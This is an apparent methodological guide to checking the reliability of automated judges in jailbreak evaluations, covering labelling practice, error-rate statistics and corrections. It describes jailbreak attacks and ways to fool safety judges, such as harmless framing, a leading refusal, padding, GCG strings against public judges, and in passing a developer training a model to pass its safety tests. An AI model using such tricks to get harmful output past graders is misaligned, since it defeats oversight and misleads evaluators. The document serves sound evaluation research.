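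Two people should label each response without seeing each other's answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), two annotators did this to check whether harmful responses were still harmful after Gao had added harmless framing. They first passed a calibration round, in which one recognised 12 of 12 harmful examples and the other 11 of 12. They then labelled 80 responses and agreed on 75. Gao reviewed the other five and concluded that all of them were harmful. In two of them, a polite refusal at the start of the response had misled one of the annotators.

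Careful people make some of the same mistakes as LLM judges, and a second labeller helps to catch them. The evaluator needs to review every disagreement between the labellers. If the evaluator rechecks only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdict, human errors that match the verdict stay in the data, and the judge's measured error rates are too low.

Some disagreements will remain after discussion because the guide doesn't settle the case or because people differ about what is harmful. Recording these as ambiguous and calculating the results both ways is better than forcing a verdict. In the worked example, five ambiguous responses in the flagged sample would change the estimated failure rate by one percentage point, while five in the unflagged sample would change it by four.

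### Separate error rates for each target system and attack

A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold for another. The HarmBench classifier made far more errors in the JailbreakBench comparison than on the HarmBench validation data. On the validation data, it missed only 2.6% of real failures and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless responses, as calculated from Gao's figures. HarmBench's developers built that dataset to validate this classifier, which may partly explain the better result.

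A judge can rank systems wrongly if its error rates differ between them. Suppose two target systems both fail 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of each system's failures. One system gives short refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless responses. The other explains at length why it won't help, and the judge wrongly flags 15%. The reported failure rates will be 13.5% and 22.5%, although the true rate is 10% for both.

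The evaluator should therefore calculate the TPR and FPR separately for each combination of target system and attack. Five systems and six attacks make 30 combinations, and 200 labels for each comes to 6,000, which would take each labeller about 100 hours. A faster plan is to collect all 200 labels for the combinations behind the main claims and fewer for the rest. But small samples can reveal only large differences, so similar error rates in them don't prove that pooling is safe.

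### Four judges on the same responses

Gao also shows how much judges can differ. Gao tested four judges on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation data, each labelled by three people, and took the majority label as the truth. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models, which Gao prompted to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the response complied with the harmful request.

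The precision and recall (TPR) in this table are Gao's. The remaining columns follow by arithmetic. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 responses. Its recall of 0.174 means there were about 270 real failures, and its precision of 0.940 means it flagged 50 responses in total.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
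| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 45% |

So the same responses give an ASR of 53% or 3% depending on the judge. All four judges have a precision above 0.8, so someone who checked only flagged responses might have accepted any of them. But the judge with the highest precision missed more than four-fifths of the failures.

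This is weak evidence about judges in general, because it comes from one author and one dataset. The three prompted judges were small open models from 2024, which Gao ran compressed to 4-bit weights. Gao didn't tune their prompts and acknowledges that the wording may account for part of the low recall. The compression probably matters less for the classifier, since the compressed version reproduced 98.7% of the original's stored verdicts, but Gao reports no such check for the other three.

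These results don't justify Gao's recommendation to prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted judge as a general rule. In the JailbreakBench comparison, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model agreed with experts more often than the HarmBench classifier did. The results support checking any judge against human labels much more strongly, because none of the four judges matched the human figure of 45%, and nobody could have known the size or direction of the error without those labels.

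### Accuracy, kappa and Youden's J

Many papers summarise a judge's agreement with humans in one number, most often accuracy, the share of responses on which the two agree. When failures are rare, accuracy is nearly useless. If 2% of responses are real failures, a judge that passes every response is 98% accurate.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of research at the National University of Singapore, reports this kind of leniency. Across 14 language models, the judges recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If nine in ten items were valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would still be about 89% accurate.

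Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) criticises using accuracy and correlation to compare judges with people, because both ignore chance agreement and so can overstate how well they agree.

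Kappa deals with the judge that passes everything, which gets a score of 0. But it also changes with the share of real failures, even when the judge doesn't. Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR, has no such dependence. This is how the three statistics come out for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%:

| Share of real failures | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
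| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | 0.85 |

At 2%, the judge and the humans would agree on 91.6% of responses by chance alone, so each disagreement lowers kappa a lot. Someone who saw only the 0.40 might discard a judge that they would have kept at 0.85, although its error rates are the same in both cases. Its accuracy of 94.9% is also lower than that of the worthless judge that passes everything.

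The same problem affects agreement between people. Gao's two annotators agreed on 94% of the 80 responses, but because all 80 turned out to be harmful, kappa would be zero or slightly negative. Gao reported the raw agreement and the reviewed cases instead.

J also has a useful practical meaning. The rate that a judge reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{FPR} + J \times \text{true rate}$$

so if J is 0.85, a real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5. With J at 0, the reported rate would stay the same whatever happened to the true rate. This relation is also the starting point for estimators that correct the failure rate for the judge's errors.

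J's weakness is that it weights TPR and FPR equally. The judge in the table and another with a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1% both have a J of 0.85. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second, because the FPR applies to the 98% of responses that are harmless. J is therefore a reasonable way to rank judges, but readers need the TPR and FPR, with their intervals, to interpret a reported rate.

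### How many people should label each response

With a fixed budget, more labellers per response means fewer responses. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off by simulating ratings fitted to five real datasets, including one on toxic comments and one on the safety of chatbot conversations. In each simulation, model A's output followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's output was a noisier version. They varied the number of labellers per item from 1 to 500 to find which division of the budget made it easiest to detect that A was better.

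The best number of raters per item depended mostly on the metric. When the models were compared with the majority vote of the human raters, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and 100 worked best on the fifth, which had 12 categories. When the models were compared with the full spread of ratings, so that a 6–4 split counted differently from a unanimous vote, the best number ranged from 40 to 240, and 1,000 ratings in total were enough for every dataset.

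Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a later summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This applies to measuring the range of opinion. For matching a majority vote, they too say that adding items helps more than adding raters.

Other results also conflict. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results for the same budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. The two papers measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict.

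A yes-or-no verdict on a jailbreak is closest to the majority-vote case, which seems to favour one labeller per response. However, these simulations compared two models to see which was better, and label noise affects both. A TPR is an absolute figure that labelling errors can distort badly when failures are rare.

Suppose a judge is perfect and 20 of 1,000 responses are real failures. A single labeller who makes errors 5% of the time will mark 19 of the 20 as failures, along with 49 of the 980 harmless responses. The judge has flagged only 19 of these 68 apparent failures, so its measured TPR is 28%. If the labels instead come from a majority vote of three such labellers who make errors independently, the measured TPR rises to about 74%, still far below the judge's true TPR of 100%.

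Assuming that raters err independently is optimistic, since a misleading response can fool several people at once. Individual raters also have habits, such as being strict about everything. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. For the chatbot safety dataset and one metric, it rose from 40 to 100.

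For a clear criterion, two labellers and a review of their disagreements seem a sensible minimum. If one labeller does most of the labelling, a second should at least relabel the whole unflagged sample, where each wrong label counts eight times in the worked example. A criterion on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a joke is hateful, needs many more raters, and the evaluator should report the spread of opinion as well as the majority view.

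Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to test their recommendations on new labels. Their numbers are so far a starting point for planning, and an evaluator could learn more from a pilot with the actual labellers.

### Tests of whether a judge can replace people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a statistical test for deciding when a language model may replace human annotators. The test needs only a modest number of labelled examples. In experiments with six language models on ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace human annotators, and the choice of prompt affected the result.

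That test assumes that the same people label every item, which is often impractical in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws a fixed number of human labels for each one, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. If agreement among the labels stays within a margin of the all-human level, the test supports the replacement. About 100 items were often enough.

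For a robustness evaluation, passing such a test is useful but insufficient. A random sample of 100 responses from a system that fails 2% of the time will contain about two failures, which is too few to show whether the judge can recognise them. The test is also easier to pass when the human annotators often disagree with each other. It determines whether the judge can replace human annotators, but interpreting an ASR requires the judge's TPR and FPR. As an additional check, an evaluator could run the test on the labels already collected for the calibration set.

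### Google's auditing guidance

The trade press article *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a method Google has published for auditing judges. The method covers whether a judge is consistent, whether it agrees with people, and whether several judges agree with each other.

To test consistency, a team has the judge grade the same output several times and measures how much the scores vary. According to Google, large variation suggests that the rubric is too ambiguous. This check needs no human labels and can reveal a bad judge, but it can't show that a judge is accurate, since one that passes everything is perfectly consistent. Calibration also has to use the same grading procedure as the real evaluation. If the evaluation uses one verdict per response, the evaluator should measure the error rates of single verdicts, because a majority of five verdicts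 from the same model is in effect a different judge.

Google recommends chance-corrected metrics for measuring a judge's agreement with people, because a lenient judge can seem accurate when most items in the test set are valid. Google is right about this problem, but kappa depends on the failure rate, so a chance-corrected score shouldn't replace the TPR and FPR.

Google recommends two ways to use several judges. A team can give each judge a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for something unrelated. It can also have at least two different models grade the same output. Comparing their assessments may show, without immediate human review, that the grading has got worse.

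A response is worth looking at when models disagree about it, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Gao's three prompted judges correctly flagged 175, 47 and 16 of the 270 real failures. With the most favourable overlap, a majority vote would have caught 63, far fewer than the best judge caught alone.

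## Testing the judge on new attacks, new models and misleading text

A judge that did well on a calibration set can do badly when an evaluator adds an attack or a target system, because the new responses may look quite different from those used to check the judge. This difference is called a distribution shift.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes three things that can make a judge less reliable. An attack can distort the response, for example by pushing the target model into producing broken or improbable text. Models differ in style, so a judge checked on one model's answers may misread another's. Some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

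Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judge flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Defences can also cause judges to make errors. Circuit Breakers, a defence from 2024, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it would otherwise write something unsafe. Beyer and colleagues point to earlier work in which a judge had a higher false positive rate on models trained this way than on the baselines, which makes the defence look weaker than it is.

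Even a large project's calibration set may not cover every attack it tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) calibrated a group of automated judges on 859 human-labelled responses to ten attacks. They added two more attacks after freezing that set, so it has no labels for either. They also left one of the twelve attacks out of the results because the judges couldn't handle it. Three of the eight systems produced fewer violations under attack than without one. They list both the judges' behaviour and real robustness as possible reasons, and only human labels for those systems' responses could show which is right.

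### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests all three shifts. The auditors drew 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench's test set and used them on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They ran five attacks, which were GCG, PAIR, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and repeated sampling of the unmodified request. GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the prompt, up to 10,000 times per request, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

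The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge graded all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. The scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or above counted as harmful. The auditors labelled 2,370 responses themselves. Labellers on Labelbox, a commercial platform, labelled another 4,272 after passing a quiz of ten examples. The auditors reviewed 90 of these assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

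The March 2026 version of the paper gives 6,642 labels in its abstract but 6,442 in a later passage. The first number matches the sum of the two batches and the abstract listed for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. The March version also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. In fact, 22% were harmful, so people rejected more than three-quarters of the StrongREJECT judge's flags.

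The auditors then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 responses in which half were harmful for every combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the large Gemma. Averaged over the judges, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

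The auditors plotted ROC curves to check whether a different cut-off would fix a judge that outputs a score. These curves show the TPR and FPR at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no cut-off could make those scores reliable.

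The auditors also found that, as the attacks progressed, human readers didn't see the responses as clearly more harmful, and the judges' accuracy stayed flat or fluctuated. This may be partly because filtering with the StrongREJECT judge had already removed most refusals, so even the early responses in the sample were fairly harmful.

Best-of-N gains most from a judge's errors, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. In one comparison it had the highest attack success rate before the auditors corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. But the flags probably aren't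 independent, because a judge that misreads one response to a request will often misread similar ones. With enough attempts, the judge will also flag several responses even when the target system never fails, so it's safer to read the flagged responses than to rely on how many there are.

### What "a coin flip" means here

The paper's main finding is that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial evaluations. Gao measured an accuracy of 90.1% for the HarmBench classifier on the data that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it. Both results can be right, because the audit contains only responses that another judge had flagged.

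Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses. Of these, 800 are easy to grade, mostly plain refusals, and the judge gets 99% of them right. On the 200 difficult ones, it gets 55% right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.902$$

or about 90%. Someone who labelled only the difficult responses would call the same judge a coin flip. The validation data had a different mix, with 45% real failures, so this doesn't reconstruct what happened. It does show how much the choice of responses can matter.

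An accuracy of 50% doesn't mean a judge answers at random, either. A second judge that shares the first one's mistakes will flag nearly everything the first one flagged. If it flags 95% of the harmful responses and 95% of the harmless ones in a balanced sample of those flagged responses, its accuracy is 50%. It might still be quite good outside this sample. For example, if the first judge flags 5% of all harmless responses, and the second flags 95% of those and 2% of the other harmless responses, the second judge's overall FPR is only 6.7%.

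*JudgeBench* (Tan et al.) is a deliberately difficult test set of paired answers to hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, also did only slightly better than guessing on it, but this result doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary questions.

Because of the filter, people reviewed only the responses that the StrongREJECT judge flagged, so the audit also can't detect the failures that judge missed. It can detect the other judges' misses only among those flagged responses, so it can't show whether false alarms outweigh missed failures overall.

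The result is still serious for anyone who reports an ASR, because only flagged responses count as successes. The labelling was also lenient in one respect, since a response that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. A criterion that required useful help would probably have rejected more of the flags. But 22% isn't an estimate of the judge's precision in other evaluations, because the auditors collected at least 105 responses for every pair of attack and model, and another team's evaluation would have a different mix of attacks and models.

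To measure a judge's overall accuracy under attack, somebody would have to repeat the audit and also label a random sample of the unflagged responses. The auditors decided against this because nearly all of those labels would have confirmed a refusal. That's true at a realistic failure rate, but a few hundred such labels would have shown whether the judges also miss many failures.

### Two judges and five million responses

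Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench prompts. They used no human labels, but had the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge (with a cut-off of 0.5) grade the same 5,269,564 responses.

The StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates, as expected, because its criterion for success is stricter. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so it could affect how systems rank. It differed widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Some attack runs didn't finish, which affects both judges' rates alike but may have changed which responses they graded.

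The two judges apply different criteria, so not all their disagreements are mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement also varies with the kind of harm. A reader who sees only one judge's ASR can't tell how much of a difference between two models comes from the choice of judge.

Beyer and colleagues also found a case where human labels changed the conclusion. On StrongREJECT, the automated judge gave o1 a safety score of 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%. In Guan and colleagues' human check, reported in an appendix, the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.38$). The judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

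Chouldechova and colleagues point out that equal accuracy on both systems wouldn't rule this out. Suppose two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 90% accurate on both. On the first, it misses 20% of the failures and flags no harmless responses. On the second, it catches every failure but also flags 20% of the harmless responses. The reported failure rates are then 40% and 60%.

Judges' bias cancels out of comparisons between target models only if their errors are similar across the targets, and using the same judges doesn't guarantee that. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which evaluates much newer models, still assumes that the bias cancels out. It argues that its panel of judges was the same for every target, so any remaining bias would shift all the rates in the same direction and leave the comparisons intact.

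Sometimes a comparison holds when the judge changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used four judges from several providers to grade the same stored responses and measure how much a defence for models that read images contributes to refusals. On the attack where the judges disagreed most, their absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack but lacked its harmful part. All four still agreed on the direction of the effect and its statistical significance. Rescoring stored responses with a second judge takes little effort, and if the effect changes sign, the claim isn't ready to publish.

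### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Many papers treat agreement between two judges as validation. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on responses to three attacks and reports 92% to 95% agreement. But GPT-4o-mini passed 98% to 100% of these responses, and Sonnet passed 93% to 96%. A judge that passed every response would therefore have agreed with Sonnet 93% to 96% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did. The defence may well work, but this agreement is not evidence that it does.

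*A Coin Flip for Safety* has a measure for the agreement of a whole panel, the Judge Concordance score. If $p_x$ is the share of judges that flag response $x$, the score is

$$S_{JC}(x) = 1 + p_x \log_2 p_x + (1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x)$$

The score is one minus the entropy of the panel's verdicts, where entropy measures how evenly the votes are split. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a 3–1 vote about 0.19 and a 2–2 vote 0. The score needs no human labels, but a unanimous panel scores 1 even when all four judges are wrong.

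The auditors compared the judges' average agreement on each request with their accuracy on it and found no reliable connection. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores also didn't bring them clearly closer to the human ratings. Low agreement can still be useful for choosing which responses people should read first, as long as they also read some on which the judges were unanimous.

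A second result from the audit suggests that the judges share their mistakes. For each judge, the auditors looked at the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, each judge would have been as accurate on these responses as it was overall. Instead, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of them. A majority vote would have made these errors look more certain.

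Discarding responses that judges disagree on raises a panel's measured agreement without making its judges more accurate. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses seven judges to label training data for smaller judges. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.23. The paper then keeps only the responses that no judge flagged or at least five flagged, and kappa rises to 0.805. The filter was bound to raise kappa because it removes disputed responses. It drops a real failure that only three judges caught but keeps one that all seven missed, labelled as safe. This may be acceptable for training, but a test set made this way would leave out the cases that most need testing.

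### ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest

The auditors published two datasets in response to these problems. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. It's useful for finding a new judge's weaknesses, but it can't give an error rate for ordinary use because this selection makes it much harder than ordinary data. It also shares the audit's filter, so a judge could do well on it and still miss failures that the StrongREJECT judge passed.

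ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70% from either 57% or 53%, as the paper gives both figures. The auditors added requests in order from the easiest to judge to the hardest, so the average had to fall as the set grew. They also measured the improvement with the same labels they'd used to select the requests, and some of the 41 were probably selected by chance. Testing the judges on new responses to the same requests would show how much of the gain is real.

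Even 70% accuracy isn't high. In a balanced sample it corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.40, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 4 points.

Dropping the hard requests also changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose a target system fails on 5% of the 41 easy requests and 20% of the 59 hard ones. Its overall failure rate is about 14%, but an evaluator who uses only the easy requests will report 5%. In other cases the reported rate could be too high, and the evaluator can't tell which without grading the hard requests. If whole kinds of harm are hard to judge, they may nearly disappear from the test, and developers will have less reason to work on them.

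ReliableBench therefore makes sense for cheaply comparing two attacks on the same requests during development. To measure a product's failure rate, an evaluator should keep the difficult requests and use the human labels on them.

### Changes of style and harmless framing

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only how responses were presented, whereas the shifts discussed so far involved new attacks, models or requests. They took 100 labelled responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one three times, as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report, and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

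They then tested changes meant to mislead the judge, such as adding harmless text to the response. The table gives the share of harmful responses each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Long harmless text at the end | Harmless text at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
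| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard had the best accuracy on the original responses, at 93%, but it missed every harmful response when there was enough harmless text around it. An evaluator could not have predicted this from its validation result. Added text affected the HarmBench classifier least, but when Eiras and colleagues made that text much longer, the classifier missed 94% of harmful responses. Style had mixed effects. Lists made all four judges slightly more accurate, while stories made Llama Guard 3 raise more false alarms.

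With 50 harmful responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The 24-point rise for the HarmBench classifier means it missed 12 more responses. The original figures may also be too favourable, because JailbreakBench's data was public before three of these judges were released, and their developers may have trained on it or on something similar. Llama Guard 3, with 92% accuracy here, is one of the four judges that performed poorly in the later audit.

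Gao tested prompted judges with a similar method. Gao took responses that a judge had correctly flagged, left the harmful text unchanged and added one of four kinds of framing: a refusal in front, harmless remarks before and after, an educational purpose, or a fictional setting. At least one of the four reversed the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier. For the prompted judges, the refusal alone reversed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases.

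The two highest figures come from only 47 and 16 responses, because those judges had caught so few failures. The result for Phi-3.5-mini is more reliable because it comes from 175 responses. The model had caught 65% of all the real failures, but would have caught 28% if an attacker could choose the best of the four framings for each response. The classifier's rate would have fallen from 97% to about 94%.

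Eiras and colleagues' long additions had already shown that the classifier's resistance has limits. Gao also attacked it with GCG, using its public weights to search for a string that would change its verdict. This worked on 21 of 30 responses that the classifier had confidently flagged (70%, 95% interval 54% to 86%). Anyone can run this search on a judge with public weights, so an evaluator who expects deliberate manipulation might keep the final judge private.

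Text can mislead a judge even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Models often open with a disclaimer and then comply, and many jailbreaks ask for a fictional or educational answer. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 warns that anyone auditing its verdicts must read whole responses, because an opening refusal can make a response that later complies look like a refusal. A developer could also deliberately manipulate the judge by training a model to pass its safety tests, or an attack could make the target system add text meant to mislead the judge.

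Both sets of experiments used open judges that are now old and mostly small, and neither shows how far the best judges of 2026 would be misled by the same framings. A newer comparison gives some reason to doubt their reliability. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool released by RAND, an American research institute. The tool automatically edits responses and checks how the judge reacts. In preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, changes to formatting, wording or length sometimes caused errors, and no judge was reliable throughout.

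A clearer rubric may help less than expected. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when it conflicted with their existing idea of what is safe. An evaluator who writes an unusual success criterion into the prompt can't assume the judge will apply it.

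### A stress test to run before use

The experiments above suggest a test that a small team could run in a few days. It starts with perhaps 100 real failures and 100 harmless responses from the development data, all ones on which the human labellers agreed. The team then makes both types of edit that the RAND tool uses, checking that the verdict stays the same when an edit keeps the meaning and changes when an edit changes it. Both are needed because a judge that flags everything would pass the first check on every real failure but fail the second.

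For the company testing its chat product for fraud, a meaning-preserving edit might add a disclaimer before a usable phishing message. A meaning-changing edit would replace the message with a general explanation of phishing but keep the tone. A person has to check a sample of the edited responses, because the model that rewrites them may soften or remove the harm.

The limits in this table are suggestions, and a team should write down its own before it sees any results.

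| Test | What to do | Result that should disqualify the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Grade the same responses five times with identical settings | The reported failure rate moves by as much as the difference the team wants to detect |
| Style and framing | Rewrite real failures in other styles and add harmless text of each kind | The TPR falls by more than 10 points for any kind |
| Removed harm | Take the harmful part out of real failures and keep the rest | The judge still flags more than 10% |
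| Useless output | Add gibberish, empty responses and repetitions of the request | The judge flags more than a few |
| Changed criterion | Alter the rubric so that the correct label changes for known responses | Most of the verdicts stay as they were |
| New attack or target | Label at least 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses from each | Flagged responses are no more likely to be real failures than unflagged ones |
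| Comparison | Measure TPR and FPR separately for the systems compared | The difference in error rates could produce the claimed result |

The repetition test catches an unset temperature, which is easy to overlook. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute, called its judge without setting a temperature. The provider applied its default of 1.0 without warning, and borderline responses switched between pass and fail from one run to the next. Tamba also shows that, contrary to a common assumption, a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts.

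If a judge's verdict changes on 10 of 100 real failures, the 95% interval for the rate of changed verdicts is about 5% to 18%, so a judge near the limit needs a larger sample. Beyer and colleagues advise checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. This is a reasonable minimum for the row on new attacks, provided that some of those responses are unflagged.

An attack that uses the judge's feedback may find text that triggers that particular judge, so the judge's verdicts on the final responses are weak evidence that the attack worked. A different judge should grade those responses, and people should read a sample. The second judge needs the same tests as the first because it may make the same mistakes.

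Applied strictly, the 10-point limit would exclude all four judges in Eiras and colleagues' table. An evaluator with no better option can restrict what the judge grades instead of rejecting it. If the judge fails only on stories, and 3% of the company's 50,000 stored responses are stories, people could read those 1,500 in about 25 hours. If it fails on padded responses, the company could have it grade each part of a response separately and count the response as flagged if any part is. This gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so the company would have to measure its FPR again. A judge whose flags carry no information about one attack shouldn't grade that attack, however well it does on the others.

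The results hold for one version of the judge with one rubric. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the company should keep the edited responses and grade them again before each new evaluation.

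## Correcting the failure rate for the judge's errors

Even a judge that passes a stress test makes errors. If the evaluator knows how often it makes each kind, arithmetic can remove their average effect on the reported failure rate. If $a$ is the true failure rate of a target system, the judge flags a fraction TPR of that share and a fraction FPR of the remaining $1-a$. The measured rate $m$ is therefore, on average,

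$$m = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Solving this equation for $a$ gives a corrected rate:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator removes the flags the judge would raise if the system never failed. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it restores real differences in failure rate to their full size.

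If System A's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 and flags 30% of the system's responses, the corrected failure rate is $(0.30 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10)$, or 25%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the formula for automated grading and shows when the raw rate is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 50% for System A's judge. Below that point, false alarms outnumber missed failures, so the raw rate is too high. A judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1% breaks even at about 3%, and it makes any system that fails more often than that look safer than it is.

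The estimator can also give impossible values. If System A's judge flagged only 8% of another system's responses, the corrected rate would be −2.5%. Chance can produce a slightly negative rate when failures are rare, but a clearly negative one suggests that the judge's error rates don't apply to that system.

### The same judge on a second system

System B also has a true failure rate of 25%. The judge catches 90% of its failures too, but wrongly flags 20% of its harmless responses. The measured rate is $0.90 \times 0.25 + 0.20 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%.

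With B's own error rates, the estimator gives $(0.375 - 0.20)/0.70$, which is 25% again. With A's error rates, it gives $(0.375 - 0.10)/0.80$, or 34.4%. An evaluator who labelled only A's responses would therefore report 25% for A and 34.4% for B, although their true rates are equal. This correction makes the comparison worse by widening the gap from 7.5 percentage points in the raw rates to 9.4.

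Real systems can behave like system B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper in which two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, for a harmful one. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Multiplying the ASR by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. The judge flags 300 of System A's 1,000 responses, and 225 of those are real failures. The judge's precision is therefore 75%, which lowers the ASR from 30% to 22.5% (30% × 75%).

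The true rate is 25%. The missing 2.5 points are the 25 real failures that the judge passed. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add the missed failures, so the result is always TPR × $a$. With a TPR of 50%, it would be half the true rate. Because the auditors labelled only flagged responses, their corrected rates are best read as lower bounds. The correction does measure how much of a reported ASR consists of false alarms, but only that.

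Precision measured on one system also can't be used for another. For System B, the judge flags 375 responses in 1,000, and 225 of those are real failures, so its precision is 60%. Applying System A's precision of 75% to both systems would give failure rates of 22.5% for A and 28.1% for B.

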